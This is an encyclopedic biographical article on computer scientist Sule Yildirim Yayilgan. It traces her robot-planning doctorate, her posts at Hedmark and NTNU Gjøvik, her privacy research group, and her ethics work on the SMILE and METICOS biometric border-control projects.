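# Sule Yildirim Yayilgan: career in artificial intelligence and information security at Gjøvik

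## Education, doctoral work on robot planning and first posts in Norway

Sule Yildirim Yayilgan is a Turkish computer scientist and a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Gjøvik, a town north of Oslo. She works in the Department of Information Security and Communication Technology (IIK in Norwegian) and has headed a research group there on privacy and data protection since 2020. Her field is artificial intelligence (AI), which she applies to border control, power grids, medical images, hate speech and criminal investigations. She trained as a computer engineer in Turkey and wrote her doctoral thesis on a robot arm.

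Most of the public record of Yildirim Yayilgan's career comes from two documents that she supplied. Her *CV* (2024) is dated July 2024 but has later additions, including a 2025 prize and a conference post for February 2026. Her NTNU staff page, *Sule Yildirim Yayilgan*, is partly in the first person and repeats long stretches of the CV, so a detail that appears in both is not independently confirmed.

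Outside records cover her publications better than her posts. Her entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists eight items for 2000–2009 under her earlier name, Sule Yildirim. All eight also appear in her own list, which is more than twice as long for those years, mainly because it includes national symposia and workshops that dblp omits. The details of her scholarships, visits abroad and 2002 prize, and the dates of her posts, come from her own account.

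### Ege University and two stays abroad

Yildirim Yayilgan earned all three of her degrees at Ege University in Izmir, Turkey: a bachelor's in computer engineering in 1993, a master's in the same subject in 1995 and a doctorate at the university's International Computer Institute in 2002. She was teaching there by 1998, when she gave an introductory computer science course to 80 students.

Yildirim Yayilgan went abroad twice on scholarships during her doctorate. She was at NTNU's computer science department from September to December 1999 on a scholarship from a cultural exchange programme between Norway and Turkey. By her account, 45 people applied and two succeeded. She then spent the year from September 2000 as a visiting scholar at the Robotics Institute of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, on a NATO research scholarship through Turkey's Scientific and Technical Research Council.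 She was also a teaching assistant there on a distributed systems course with 150 students.

Her thesis is independently confirmed by a list of 231 theses from the institute, which Ege University publishes using data from Turkey's national thesis database. Hers is number 120409, "Bir robot kolu için görüntü destekli akıllı iş planlayıcısı", with the English title "A Vision Guided Intelligent Task Planner for a Robot Arm". It is the earliest doctoral thesis on the list, and the other eight theses from 2002 are all master's theses.

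Ten years earlier, Güngöraydınoğlu (1992) had written a thesis on modelling the surroundings of a robot arm, *Robot kolu uygulamaları için bir çevre modelleyici*, in Ege University's computer engineering department. Nothing on record connects it to Yildirim's thesis. In November 2002 Yildirim's doctoral work won first prize in physical and mathematical sciences at a project competition run by EBILTEM, Ege's science and technology centre, with a jury that included people from industry.

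### A planner for a robot arm

In AI, planning means working out a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. *Selecting Actions and Making Decisions* (Geffner, 2005) describes actions in the usual way, by their preconditions (what must hold before the action can start), positive effects (what it makes true), negative effects (what it makes false) and cost. A planner replans when the world turns out differently and the rest of the plan no longer works.

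Take an invented case. A robot arm has to put a red block in a tray. The gripper is empty and nothing lies on the red block, so the plan has two steps: pick up the red block, put it in the tray. While the arm is swinging over, somebody sets a green block on top of the red one. The first step has lost one of its preconditions. These are the actions the planner knows:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
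|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up red block | Gripper empty, nothing on red block | Arm holds red block | Gripper empty |
| Put red block in tray | Arm holds red block | Red block in tray, gripper empty | Arm holds red block |
| Pick up green block | Gripper empty, nothing on green block | Arm holds green block, nothing on red block | Gripper empty |
| Put green block on table | Arm holds green block | Green block on table, gripper empty | Arm holds green block |

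The repair adds two steps before the old plan, picking up the green block and putting it on the table. The original two steps then work as before.

A person can see the answer at once when there are only four actions, but a planner with hundreds needs a way to tell which ones lead towards the goal. Geffner gives a formula for estimating the distance to the goal. In this formula, g(p; s) is the estimated cost of making a fact p true from a situation s. If p already holds, g(p; s) = 0. Otherwise, it is the smallest value of cost(a) + g(pre(a); s) among all actions a that make p true, where pre(a) stands for the preconditions of a. The estimated cost of several facts is the sum of their separate costs.

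Counting each action as one step, the formula estimates that before the mishap, holding the red block takes one step and getting it into the tray takes two, which is correct. Afterwards, it estimates one step to clear the red block, two to hold it and three to reach the goal. The goal actually takes four steps. The formula misses one because it ignores negative effects: picking up the green block fills the gripper, and the arm has to empty it before it can pick up the red one. Geffner accepts such errors because the exact values are intractable to compute, while the estimate takes little computation and is still good enough to guide planning.

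A planner could also discard the old plan and start again. In the year of the thesis, researchers were still studying whether that is wasteful. Koenig, Furcy and Bauer (2002), in *Heuristic Search-Based Replanning*, pointed out that replanning can be much faster than planning from scratch when a system faces a series of similar tasks. They presented SHERPA, a replanner that guarantees plans as good as those made from scratch. In the example, the planner saves work by keeping the last two steps.

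None of this helps unless the robot detects the green block, which requires vision. Before each step, the planner can use a camera image to compare the actual state of the table with the expected one. Without vision, the arm would close its gripper on the wrong thing or carry on with the gripper empty.

Machine learning lets a program improve at a task from examples or experience, without a programmer having to write every rule by hand. A robot of this kind might use it to recognise blocks in camera images, or to learn which grasps tend to slip so that the planner can avoid them.

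The titles of her papers show the order in which these parts came together. The first paper, written with Turhan Tunali in 1999, was on "uncertainty in robotic tasks", the problem that makes replanning necessary. In 2002 they published a proposal for a planning and replanning framework at a Turkish symposium on AI and neural networks, and then "The Implementation of a Robotic Replanning Framework", so a working version existed by then. "Learning based" and "vision guided" first appear together in a title in 2003, the year after her doctorate. She presented that framework alone in Las Vegas in 2004, with a case study. Tunali co-authored four of her robotics papers and one paper about smart cards in health care. He may well have supervised her thesis, but neither her CV nor the thesis list names a supervisor.

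Researchers are still working on the problem, but with newer methods than those of 2002. Skreta, Zhou and colleagues (2024) observe in *RePLan* that a robot with a formally correct plan can still fail, because the plan is imperfect or because something unexpected happens around it. To address this, they use large language models for planning and vision-language models, which handle images as well as text, for perception. In *Towards Self-Reliant Robots*, a doctoral thesis at Lund University in Sweden, Ahmad (2025) tackles failures during execution with vision-language models and reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. Yildirim and Tunali had named the same three parts, planning, vision and learning, in a 2003 title, but the components have become far more capable since.

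### Hedmark University College

In 2004 she returned to NTNU in Trondheim for a postdoctoral period, which her CV lists with her degrees rather than her jobs. She gave 80 per cent of the lectures in a master's course on neural networks and related methods. The same year she became an associate professor at Hedmark University College, a public college in eastern Norway, and stayed until she moved to Gjøvik in 2009.

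Yildirim Yayilgan headed the computer science department at Hedmark, but it is uncertain whether she started in 2005 or 2006. Her CV gives 2005 in the employment history and 2006 in the list of memberships. Her staff page also gives both dates, with 2005 in the biography and work experience and 2006 under administrative activities. The earlier date fits better with the rest of the employment history, where her associate professorship ends in 2005, but no outside record confirms either date.

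From 2005 she was also responsible for the degree in game programming. The department was small, and as its head she taught data structures, data communications, operating systems and mathematics to classes of 15 to 35 students. Her research also included games. She lists a 2007–2009 project on a common platform for game development, and in 2008 she and Sindre Berg Stene, whose master's thesis she supervised, published a survey of AI in game agents, the characters that the computer controls. These characters have much the same problem as the robot arm, since they must choose their next action in a world that other players keep changing.

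In 2005 the college funded a small project on security in adaptive distributed systems, which are networks of computers that reorganise themselves as conditions change. She and Demissie Aredo presented the work at a European information systems conference in Gothenburg in 2006. The paper was her first with "security" in the title, and information security later became her field.

### Symbols, algorithms and the cerebellum

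Most of her theoretical papers from 2005 to 2008 are about whether thinking requires explicit symbols and step-by-step procedures.

Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit statements, such as "nothing lies on the red block", and reasons by applying rules to them. The planner in the example is symbolic, so a programmer can read the statement and see why the arm moved. Connectionist AI uses networks of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, with connections of varying strength between them. Such a network learns by adjusting these strengths, and what it has learned is spread over all of them, so no single unit has to represent the red block. The course she taught at NTNU in 2004 was on connectionist AI, although her own thesis, on a task planner, belongs by its subject to symbolic AI.

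People can state a plan in words, explain it, and chain together steps they have never combined before, which is easy to account for if the mind uses something like symbols. On the other hand, nobody has found symbols in nerve cells, and neural networks handle noisy input that makes rigid rules fail.

A related dispute, over whether an intelligent system needs a hierarchy of control, did produce experiments. Joanna Bryson, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, observed that hierarchical control had become unfashionable and that parallel models, many of them neural, had replaced it. In *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection*, she tested a hierarchical system against fully parallel ones in a fast-changing simulated world with many conflicting goals, and the hierarchical system did better. Her result is evidence against the idea that such structure is a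 handicap when things change quickly. It does not show that minds use symbols, since a hierarchy can consist of simple reactions.

Yildirim took up the question at a workshop that Bryson helped to organise in Edinburgh in July 2005. Its subject was action selection, which Bryson, Prescott and Seth (2005) define in *Modeling Natural Action Selection* as "an agent's continuous problem of choosing what to do next". They asked contributors to compare a model directly with data from living animals or humans. The editors placed Yildirim's four-page paper, "Innate Planning Mechanisms", under "Symbolic Approaches", next to Geffner's. The word "innate" suggests a claim about the brain as well as robots, that some capacity to plan is there from birth. The editors did not regard the volume as a substantial archival publication, so the paper is best read as an early statement of an idea.

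A year later, she treated the idea as a question in "Does the Human Brain Have Algorithms?", a paper written with Ronald Beachell for a 2006 conference in Las Vegas. An algorithm is an exact procedure with a finite number of steps. If the brain follows such procedures when it plans, a program like the block planner is a candidate model of human thought. If orderly behaviour instead arises from nerve cells that don't individually follow the procedure, the program may be useful engineering, but we can learn little about people from it.

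The 2007 paper she wrote with Beachell and Henning Veflingstad, on detecting unusual rocks during space exploration, has "non-symbolic algorithms" in its title. The phrase distinguishes following an algorithm from using symbols. A neural network on a computer follows an algorithm, since the computer adjusts the connections by an exact rule, but it can do so without any statement about rocks. Showing that the brain has algorithms would therefore not be enough to show that it has symbols.

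Her work with James Houk of Northwestern University was more closely tied to brain research. Houk had reviewed papers for the Edinburgh workshop and contributed one on how loops through structures deep in the brain select actions. There is no record of whether he and Yildirim met there, but their first joint paper, "Agents of the Mind to Emerge in Netlogo", written with Gregory Dam, followed in 2006. NetLogo is a programming environment for agent-based models, in which many simple units each follow a few local rules and the modeller observes the overall pattern they produce. The three published a second paper on these "mind agents" in 2007, again with Yildirim as first author, and in June 2008 she was a visiting professor at Northwestern.

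The collaboration's one journal article appeared in *Complexity* in 2008. It concerns two-way signals between the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, and the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head that helps to control movement. According to the title, voluntary motor commands come from the "nonlinear dynamics" of microscopic modules. Nonlinear means that output is not proportional to input, so a small change in a signal can tip a module from one pattern of activity into another. dblp lists six authors, with Yildirim third and Houk last. Judging by the two NetLogo papers, she probably worked on the simulation, though Uri Wilensky, who created NetLogo, is also among the six. Her thesis had also dealt with how an arm comes to move, but there a planner worked out the task, while here the command to move arose from the activity of small circuits.

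## Posts, research group and teaching at Gjøvik since 2009

In 2009 Yildirim Yayilgan left Hedmark for Gjøvik University College, where she became an associate professor in the Faculty of Computer Science and Media Technology. She has worked in Gjøvik ever since, and the college became part of NTNU in 2016.

### From college to university

An engineering college and a nursing school merged to form the college in 1994, according to NTNU's official history. Nils Kalstad Svendsen, who became dean of her faculty in 2014, writes in his CV that its budgeted project income rose from 7 million kroner in 2012 to 44 million in 2016.

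Her own work moved from games towards security. In 2010 she gave a talk on designing games for military training and worked on a small project about software agents for investigating scenes of evidence. In 2011 she joined the Norwegian Biometrics Laboratory and a project on managing identities at sports events.

NTNU's board voted in January 2015 to recommend a merger with the university colleges in Gjøvik, Ålesund and Sør-Trøndelag. The board discussed the merger at every meeting that year, according to the university's annual report, *Årsrapport 2015*. The government approved the merger on 19 June, and it took effect on 1 January 2016. NTNU describes itself in its opening accounts as taking over the three colleges, so it became Yildirim Yayilgan's employer that day, and her workplace stayed the same.

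IIK was founded a year later, in 2017, according to NTNU's *About the department*. In *Faglig organisering*, a 2016 NTNU board paper on academic organisation, the rector had proposed forming it from the Norwegian Information Security Laboratory (NISLab) in Gjøvik and the Department of Telematics, whose work on telephone exchanges and computer networks went back to the 1960s. The founding year agrees with the career of Svendsen, who was dean of the old Gjøvik faculty until December 2016 and head of IIK from January 2017. Yildirim Yayilgan dates her start at IIK to 2016, slightly before the official founding, but she also has a separate 2016 entry at the old faculty under NTNU, which fits the official dates.

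Yildirim Yayilgan is a professor at IIK, where she leads a research group. She has had two employers since 2009, and IIK did not exist for the first seven years of that period, although her NTNU staff page lists her as working there "since 2009". The department she headed "between 2005-2009", according to the same page, was at Hedmark, not IIK.

She became a full professor in 2020. That spring she completed a 20-hour module on compiling a teaching portfolio, which Norwegian academics need to apply for promotion. According to the Research Council of Norway's *Evaluation of Mathematics, ICT and Technology 2023-2024* (2024), a review by professors from other countries, IIK had 20 full professors. Only two were women, so she was presumably one of them. IIK expects its professors to spend 40 per cent of their time on research, 40 per cent on teaching and 20 per cent on administration. The reviewers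 thought 10 per cent was enough for administration.

In January and August 2026 NTNU also listed her under its Department of Language and Literature, but the entry had gone by late November. The university gives no reason for the affiliation, which may have come from her work on language teaching. Between 2022 and 2024 she led one project on AI in foreign-language education and NTNU's part of another, and in 2023 she co-wrote a paper on the usability of ChatGPT for learning English.

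### The privacy and data protection group

Yildirim Yayilgan has headed MR PET, the Multidisciplinary Research group on Privacy and data protEcTion, since 2020. Privacy is a person's interest in keeping parts of life free from intrusion. Data protection rules apply to anyone who handles information about identifiable people, even when the information is not secret.

Electricity supply illustrates the difference between privacy and data protection. A meter that sends hourly readings can reveal when a family is asleep or on holiday, which affects their privacy even if the power company follows every rule. If the company collects phone numbers to warn customers of power cuts and then uses them to sell insurance, it has a data protection problem, although anyone could find the numbers in a directory.

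The group's statement of purpose is mainly about data protection. According to NTNU's *Multidisciplinary Research group on Privacy and data protEcTion (MR PET)*, everyone has a right to the protection of their personal data, and others may process it only fairly, for specified purposes, and with consent or another legal basis. The wording closely follows Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is separate from the Charter's article on the right to a private life.

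MR PET works on smart infrastructure, law enforcement, healthcare, education and energy. Its members have backgrounds in AI, cybersecurity and data protection, and they work with research institutions, companies and public bodies. Part of their work is to find weak points in a system, simulate an attack and demonstrate the damage. They also study how to build privacy safeguards into a system from the start and how to share data with countries outside the EU.

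One of the master's topics on offer is machine learning on encrypted data. In 2020, Yildirim Yayilgan co-wrote a paper in this area with Ferhat Ozgur Catak and others, on grouping similar records using partially homomorphic encryption, which allows one kind of calculation, such as addition, without decrypting the numbers first.

Suppose three households use 3, 5 and 4 units of electricity. Each encrypts its own figure, a server adds the encrypted figures, and the power company, which holds the key, decrypts only the total of 12. The server never handles an unencrypted reading. But encryption alone doesn't guarantee privacy, because if the company already knows that two of the households used 3 and 5, it can subtract these from 12 to find the third.

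NTNU says the group has ten current projects but does not name them. The figure is probably a few years old, since the same text describes the EU's AI Act as a proposal, and the act became law in 2024. It would fit early 2023, when ten of the dated projects on her staff page were running. All ten have since ended. In November 2026, only three of the projects NTNU listed for her had not passed an end date: HEALTH-AI, which trains health workers and engineers to use AI responsibly; NettKISS, a research network on trustworthy AI and security; and a project on preventing online behaviour that incites violence.

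The Research Council of Norway's reviewers assessed four broad disciplines at IIK instead of the actual research groups, a division they called "very artificial", and gave no verdict on MR PET. They counted eight groups but named seven, omitting MR PET, possibly by mistake. MR PET is among the eight groups on the department's own list, NTNU's *Research*, as of November 2026. The reviewers found little collaboration between IIK's research areas and urged the department to involve Gjøvik more in joint research.

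### Leading a group, a project and a work package

Leading a research group is an ongoing job that does not depend on one grant. At IIK, the group leader deals with partners, while the group holds seminars, offers doctoral courses and runs most of its own equipment. Individual researchers, not the group leader, are responsible for their own projects.

A project leader is responsible for a whole project, which has its own budget and end date. In a large project, several institutions usually divide the work into packages, and a work package leader is responsible for one of them. That can be a substantial job, but the whole project's budget is a poor measure of its size.

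The difference matters for the funding table in Yildirim Yayilgan's CV, which covers projects from 2011 to 2024 and uses a rate of 10 kroner to the euro. The sums below are grouped by her role and leave out CINELDI, a research centre for electricity grids, because she does not give its total budget.

| Her role | Entries | Total project budgets | NTNU's share | IIK's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
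| Project leader or main applicant | 5 | €1.63m | €1.63m | €1.63m |
| Work package leader | 6 | €15.76m | €3.75m | €1.75m |
| Other roles | 5 | €2.89m | €0.24m | €0.18m |
| All | 16 | €20.28m | €5.62m | €3.57m |

Her own total for NTNU's share is higher, at €5.92 million. The gap is almost exactly the €300,000 she expected from CINELDI, so she appears to have counted the centre in NTNU's share but not in the €20.28 million. For IIK she gives €3.53 million, slightly less than the sum of her entries. The IIK column also includes money from before the department existed.

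More than three quarters of the €20.28 million comes from projects in which she led one work package. SMILE and METICOS, the two border control projects, account for €5 million each, and NTNU received less than a tenth of each amount. In MAAS, a €1 million project on antenna sensors, she led a work package for which IIK received no funding.

The €1.63 million is the best guide to the money for which she had overall responsibility. Most of it went to an exchange programme with the Balkans. It also includes three internal NTNU grants, including a 250,000-kroner reward for an EU proposal that scored well. But the table omits the two language-teaching projects and AQMA, an air quality project in which she led a work package.

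### Teaching

Two of her first courses in Gjøvik were on games, a field she knew from running the game programming degree at Hedmark. She taught game programming until 2011 and game design until 2012, each to about 40 students. She also taught a general AI course for about 45 students, which covered symbolic methods and neural networks, and a master's course on searching images, video and sound by their content instead of by captions.

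In 2010 she added a master's course on image analysis, a subject she later applied to medical images. One basic technique is filtering, which can remove a speck from a photograph by replacing the brightness of each pixel with the average of that pixel and its eight neighbours. A one-pixel speck with a brightness of 200 on a background of 20 then falls to (200 + 8 × 20) / 9 = 40. The filter also blurs edges that the viewer may need, such as the outline of a mole.

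Her move towards security is clearest in the doctoral course IMT6171. When she began teaching it in 2011, it was called "Real-time AI for robotics and simulated environments" and had three students. By November 2026, NTNU was using the same code for a course on AI and machine learning in information security. Her other current courses include data science for security and investigation, and "Ethical and Compliance Aspects for Cybersecurity Assurance". Assurance means producing evidence that a system meets its security requirements.

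By her own count she has supervised 41 master's theses since 2007, in Gjøvik and elsewhere. Between 2010 and 2014 she and Tone Vold also published several papers on role play as a way of learning, including one about a course at Hedmark.

### The exchange with Albania, Kosovo and Macedonia

Judging by the budgets in her CV, the largest project Yildirim Yayilgan has led was the Academic Exchange for Progress, which ran from 2011 to 2016 with 11 million kroner from Norway's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. She organised and spoke at workshops in Albania, Kosovo and Macedonia (now North Macedonia), for which she reports 40 participants. Through this programme and the EU's Erasmus+ scheme, she also coordinated internships for about 30 exchange students at IT companies in the Gjøvik region between 2011 and 2018.

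The cooperation continued after the programme ended. From 2015 to 2022 she led four Erasmus+ exchange projects, two with Kosovo and two with the University of Tirana, worth €333,920 in all. She was a visiting professor in Tirana in December 2016 and returned in 2018 to teach a ten-day AI course to master's students in information security. From 2019 she took part in a project to develop a doctoral programme in information and communication technology for Kosovo.

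Some of the work led to publications. In 2015 she and six co-authors published a chapter on transferring knowledge and technology between Norway and the Balkans, and in 2016 she co-wrote a paper on an electronic health record system for Albania. Yildirim Yayilgan does not report the exchange's longer-term results, such as how many students completed a degree or what the universities changed afterwards.

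### Publications and national role

NTNU credits her with "more than 100 journal and conference papers". Her staff page listed 12 academic publications for 2025 and nine for 2026 by late November. Most are on hate speech, medical data or border control, and all have co-authors.

Her latest published citation figures are from August 2024, when Google Scholar listed 1,844 citations of her work. Her h-index was 22, meaning that 22 of her publications had at least 22 citations each, and her i10-index was 52, the number of publications with at least ten citations. These figures are more than two years old and have probably risen. They are hard to compare with figures from other databases because Google Scholar covers a wider range of documents than most.

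Outside the university, she has been on the steering committee of the Norwegian Artificial Intelligence Society since 2010, the year she organised its conference in Gjøvik for about 100 people. She is also serving on a national reference group on societal security from July 2024 to June 2027. In Norway, societal security (*samfunnssikkerhet*) means a society's ability to prevent and handle events that threaten lives or essential services, such as a long power cut. Neither her CV nor her staff page names the body that appointed the group.

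## Border control, privacy and her views on AI ethics

Much of Yildirim Yayilgan's published work on ethics concerns border control. She led work packages in two EU projects on the subject, SMILE and METICOS. SMILE built a system for biometric checks (recognising people by bodily traits such as fingerprints, irises or faces) at land borders, and METICOS studied whether people accept such technology. Her main co-author on the subject is Mohamed Abomhara, a senior researcher at IIK and a member of her group, MR PET. According to NTNU's *Mohamed Ali Saleh Abomhara*, he took his doctorate at the University of Agder in 2018 with a thesis on access to healthcare information.

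### SMILE and her part in it

The EU fully funded SMILE, which ran from July 2017 to June 2020, according to CORDIS (2020), the EU's database of research projects. A Greek research centre coordinated the project. The coordinator, Dimitrios Tzovaras, said in CORDIS's *New approach enables fast and secure crossing of EU borders* that the project aimed to let guards check travellers with mobile equipment instead of at fixed stations.

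Yildirim Yayilgan lists herself as one of the project's two initiators. She says she joined its management board in 2016, before the project began, and she became head of its ethics board in 2018. She was therefore judging a project she had helped to start. An insider knows the system and can get it changed early, but finds it harder than an outsider to say that nobody should build it.

*SMILE*, a critical profile by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, describes an "ethical helpdesk board" of five experts tasked with monitoring the project independently. The board included an external member and commented mainly on informed consent, privacy and confidentiality. AlgorithmWatch does not name the experts, but this is probably the board she headed.

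### What a check collects

SMILE moved part of the border check to before the journey, much as airlines do with online check-in. *SMILE SMart mobILity at the European land borders*, a summary by the related EU project PERSONA, describes this order of steps, as does AlgorithmWatch.

| Step | What happens | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration | The traveller sends trip details and biometric data through an app | A leak exposes traits that the traveller cannot change |
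| Database check and risk analysis | The system searches national and international databases and rates the traveller's risk | The traveller never learns the rating and so cannot correct a mistake |
| Choice of lane | Low-risk travellers use a fast lane and the rest a standard one | Some groups may end up in the slow lane more often |
| Check at the border | A device compares the traveller's face or another trait with the registered data | The device rejects a genuine traveller |
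| Record of the crossing | The authorities hold the time, the vehicle and the names of companions | Other agencies use the record for a different purpose |

The comparison at the border produces a similarity score, and the operator sets the minimum score for a match. If the minimum is 80, the device rejects a traveller with a cut finger who scores 74. Lowering it to 70 lets her through, but also admits an impostor who scores 72. SMILE tried to reduce both kinds of error by combining several traits, which meant collecting more sensitive data about each traveller.

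It also planned to use "soft" biometrics, such as skin colour, gender, age group, facial hair and glasses. These traits cannot identify a person on their own. They can help confirm a match, but they can also support ethnic profiling.

*How to do it right* (Abomhara, Yildirim Yayilgan and colleagues, 2019) sets out the Gjøvik researchers' framework for dealing with such harms. The framework starts from an ethical, social or legal challenge, identifies the value at stake, assesses the risk and then lists what the border police should consider. For example, if a system gives travellers no choice of trait, the value at stake is dignity, and the remedy is to offer a choice where possible. The framework is a checklist for thinking a problem through, and the researchers say it will not supply specific answers.

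Some of the harms that Abomhara and colleagues list arise from people's physical characteristics. In a British study, 0.62 per cent of disabled participants could not register a fingerprint, a face or an iris. Abomhara and colleagues apply this rate to the 70 million disabled people in the EU and estimate that 434,000 would be affected. The estimate is rough because it assumes that one sample represents the whole EU, but it shows how a small failure rate can exclude many people. Fingerprints are also hard to capture from children under three, and matches become less reliable as a child grows.

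Their main example of reuse is Eurodac, the EU's fingerprint database for asylum seekers. Governments set it up to help decide which country should handle an asylum claim, and later allowed police forces to search the fingerprints collected for that purpose.

AlgorithmWatch reports that SMILE tested its technology at Nădlac, on Romania's border with Hungary, and at Ruse, on Bulgaria's border with Romania. The project gave both pilots scores between 0.88 and 0.95 and called them successful. But at Nădlac it could take more than a minute to capture a face in poor light, and guards sometimes had to ask travellers to move somewhere brighter. While still testing the system for borders, the project also ran a third pilot that used it to control entry to a high-security building. The results were moderate, which the project blamed partly on the pandemic.

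### What guards and travellers thought

The project team visited both crossings in spring 2018, watched the guards at work and interviewed them. It also surveyed 40 border guards and 90 travellers through two online questionnaires. Abomhara, Yildirim Yayilgan and colleagues report the results in *A comparison of primary stakeholders' views on the deployment of biometric technologies* (2021).

Guards said that checking a car took two or three minutes if the documents were valid and no database raised an alert. A bus usually took 10 to 30 minutes. They expected biometrics to make checks faster and more accurate. Half of the 40 guards were passport control officers, and half had more than ten years' experience.

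The travellers' main answers were:

| Answer | Share of travellers |
|---|---|
| Automated checks should improve speed and flow | 80.9% |
| Had experienced long queues at borders | 70.4% |
| Expected difficulties with automated systems | 65.2% |
| Worried about theft or misuse of personal data | 46.7% |
| Thought extensive data collection could violate privacy | 46.7% |
| Felt uncomfortable with police recording their features | 30.7% |

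Abomhara and colleagues conclude that border guards stress security and convenience while travellers stress privacy. The figures only partly support this. Four in five travellers wanted more automation, and each privacy concern was chosen by fewer than half. The two groups also answered different questions, and the paper gives no percentages for the guards' opinion of biometrics to compare with the travellers'.

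The sample is also a problem. Three quarters of the travellers were men, four fifths were under 45, and 14.4 per cent had never crossed an EU land border. Even with a random sample of 90, the 46.7 per cent figures would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The researchers say they had too few responses for a firm conclusion.

### Why privacy "can not be absolute"

The best-known publication from this work is *Border Control and Use of Biometrics* (2020), a chapter that Yildirim Yayilgan wrote with Abomhara, Marina Shalaginova of NTNU and Zoltán Székely, then at a Hungarian law enforcement faculty. The chapter sets out "reasons why the right to privacy can not be absolute".

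A right is absolute if nothing can justify limiting it. The ban on torture is absolute, so a state may not torture one person even to save many. Privacy has a weaker status in European law. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on it if they are necessary and proportionate, and either serve a recognised public interest or protect other people's rights. The EU's Court of Justice has also ruled that the protection of personal data is not an absolute right. The chapter's conclusion that privacy is not absolute is therefore correct under current law, whether or not its own arguments succeed.

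Its first argument is that travellers have to give up some privacy for the sake of security. States must check who crosses the EU's external borders, a check works only if the guard can establish who the traveller is, and biometrics can do this more reliably than a guard with a passport photograph. The claim about reliability rests partly on the opinions of border guards, most of whom told the SMILE team that biometrics were justified and necessary.

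The next argument is that risk analysis, which searches large databases for patterns of suspicious behaviour, is in tension with data protection law. The law requires authorities to collect no more personal data than they need, but the predictions improve with more data.

The chapter's last topic is privacy by design, the practice of building safeguards into a system from the start. Typical safeguards are deleting data early and replacing names with codes. But border checks depend on linking data to a particular person, and Abomhara and colleagues conclude that technical means alone cannot resolve this conflict. They add that many software developers do not understand privacy requirements well.

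The arguments about risk analysis and design show that two aims conflict, but not which one should give way. Someone could accept every premise and still conclude that border authorities should do less risk analysis. If developers know too little about privacy, that is a reason to train them rather than to weaken the right to privacy.

Even a right that is not absolute can rule out a particular system. A measure is necessary if no less intrusive one would achieve the aim about as well, and proportionate if the benefit is worth the intrusion. In the chapter, Abomhara and colleagues do not claim that biometric borders pass either test. They call the effectiveness of biometrics "still questionable" and say that they cannot yet answer whether privacy should yield to national security.

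They also read one of the legal exemptions narrowly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, lets states relax some rules when security requires it. In the researchers' view, this exemption covers specific investigations and individual requests, not the systematic processing of everyone's data at a border. If they are right, it cannot justify routine biometric checks, and the authorities need another legal basis.

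The case that biometrics are necessary looks weak if the aim is shorter queues, because guards also inspect engines, interiors and luggage, and biometrics do not speed up those checks. The case is better for preventing identity fraud, which guards described as common, although the survey was too small to show how common. But Abomhara and colleagues concede that Europe's automated gates could not detect the forged or corruptly obtained documents that the most dangerous travellers use.

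Proportionality depends on how much data the system collects. An automated gate can compare a traveller's face with the data in the passport chip. SMILE added advance registration, a risk rating and soft biometrics, each of which needs its own justification.

Consent does not solve the privacy problem in biometric border control. In *An Example of Privacy and Data Protection Best Practices* (2021), Abomhara and Yildirim Yayilgan derive 17 requirements from the GDPR and write that biometric processing at borders mostly depends on travellers' express consent. According to the stakeholder study from the same year, border authorities work under partly different laws, which do not require informed consent. Even where consent is required, a traveller who must either give a fingerprint or turn back has little freedom to refuse, a dilemma the 2020 chapter raises.

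### The objection from AlgorithmWatch

AlgorithmWatch objects that SMILE put efficiency before fundamental rights. It counts nine of the project's ten stated goals as concerned with security and law enforcement. It also finds that the ethics assessments dealt mostly with data privacy and legal requirements and neglected the wider effects on society.

AlgorithmWatch supports this with the researchers' own words. They had written that the case for biometric borders is essentially utilitarian, meaning that it weighs the group's interests against the individual's rights. They argued that this treats the individual as a means to the majority's ends, and cited two scholars who would instead weigh one individual's rights against another's. AlgorithmWatch calls the passage a "fundamental rebuke" of the logic behind SMILE.

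AlgorithmWatch attributes the passage to the 2020 chapter, but it appears in *How to do it right*. AlgorithmWatch also reports that the researchers said the utilitarian argument "is the wrong argument", while Abomhara and colleagues wrote that it "could be a wrong argument". The firmer wording may come from an internal SMILE report that AlgorithmWatch discusses at the same point.

The framework in *How to do it right* covers dignity, discrimination and children's rights as well as privacy, so the complaint that the ethics work was too narrow is less fair to it than to the project reports. But it assumes that borders will use biometrics and is about how to run them properly. The researchers say they are not trying to decide what is ethical. That leaves open AlgorithmWatch's main question of whether a largely automated border can respect the rights of every traveller.

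### METICOS and the prediction of acceptance

The METICOS project dealt with border technologies from the travellers' side. According to NTNU, it ran from 2020 to 2024 and aimed to build a platform that combines information from many sources to assess how efficient these technologies are and whether users accept them. NTNU lists Yildirim Yayilgan as a member of the project's management board. In 2021 she gave a talk on a "social toolkit" to the project's Estonian pilot.

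Sarang Shaikh completed a doctorate at NTNU in 2025 with the thesis "Predicting and Improving Technology Acceptance for Border Control Technologies". NTNU's record lists Yildirim Yayilgan, Erjon Zoto and Abomhara alongside Shaikh, presumably as supervisors. The four published together on the subject from 2022.

Their papers use two main sources of information, one of which is social media. A 2022 paper used a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to study what people think of smart borders. A 2025 paper analysed Twitter posts in several languages with zero-shot learning, in which a model sorts texts into categories without training on labelled examples of the task. For example, it might label "the gate didn't recognise my face" as a complaint about reliability.

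The other source is the project's own trials. In 2025 the four published a dataset on travellers' acceptance from the METICOS pilots in *Data in Brief*, a journal for describing research data. Trial data are useful because people who post about border gates may not be typical travellers, and some may never have used a gate. But people who agree to take part in a trial may be more favourable than average.

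In a 2023 paper, Shaikh and Yildirim Yayilgan moved from measuring opinion to predicting it, using an agent-based model of acceptance at border crossings. She had used the same kind of model for the brain in 2006. In a border version, each simulated traveller could follow a simple rule, such as becoming more willing to use a gate after seeing others pass quickly. The 2024 paper in *Scientific Reports*, "From Insights to Action", proposed a "social sensing toolkit" for predicting acceptance.

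People's willingness to use a system does not settle whether it is justified. If 95 of 100 travellers like a fingerprint gate and the other five cannot use it because their fingers are injured or worn, acceptance is 95 per cent whether or not those five have a decent alternative. People may also accept a gate only because the other queue takes two hours.

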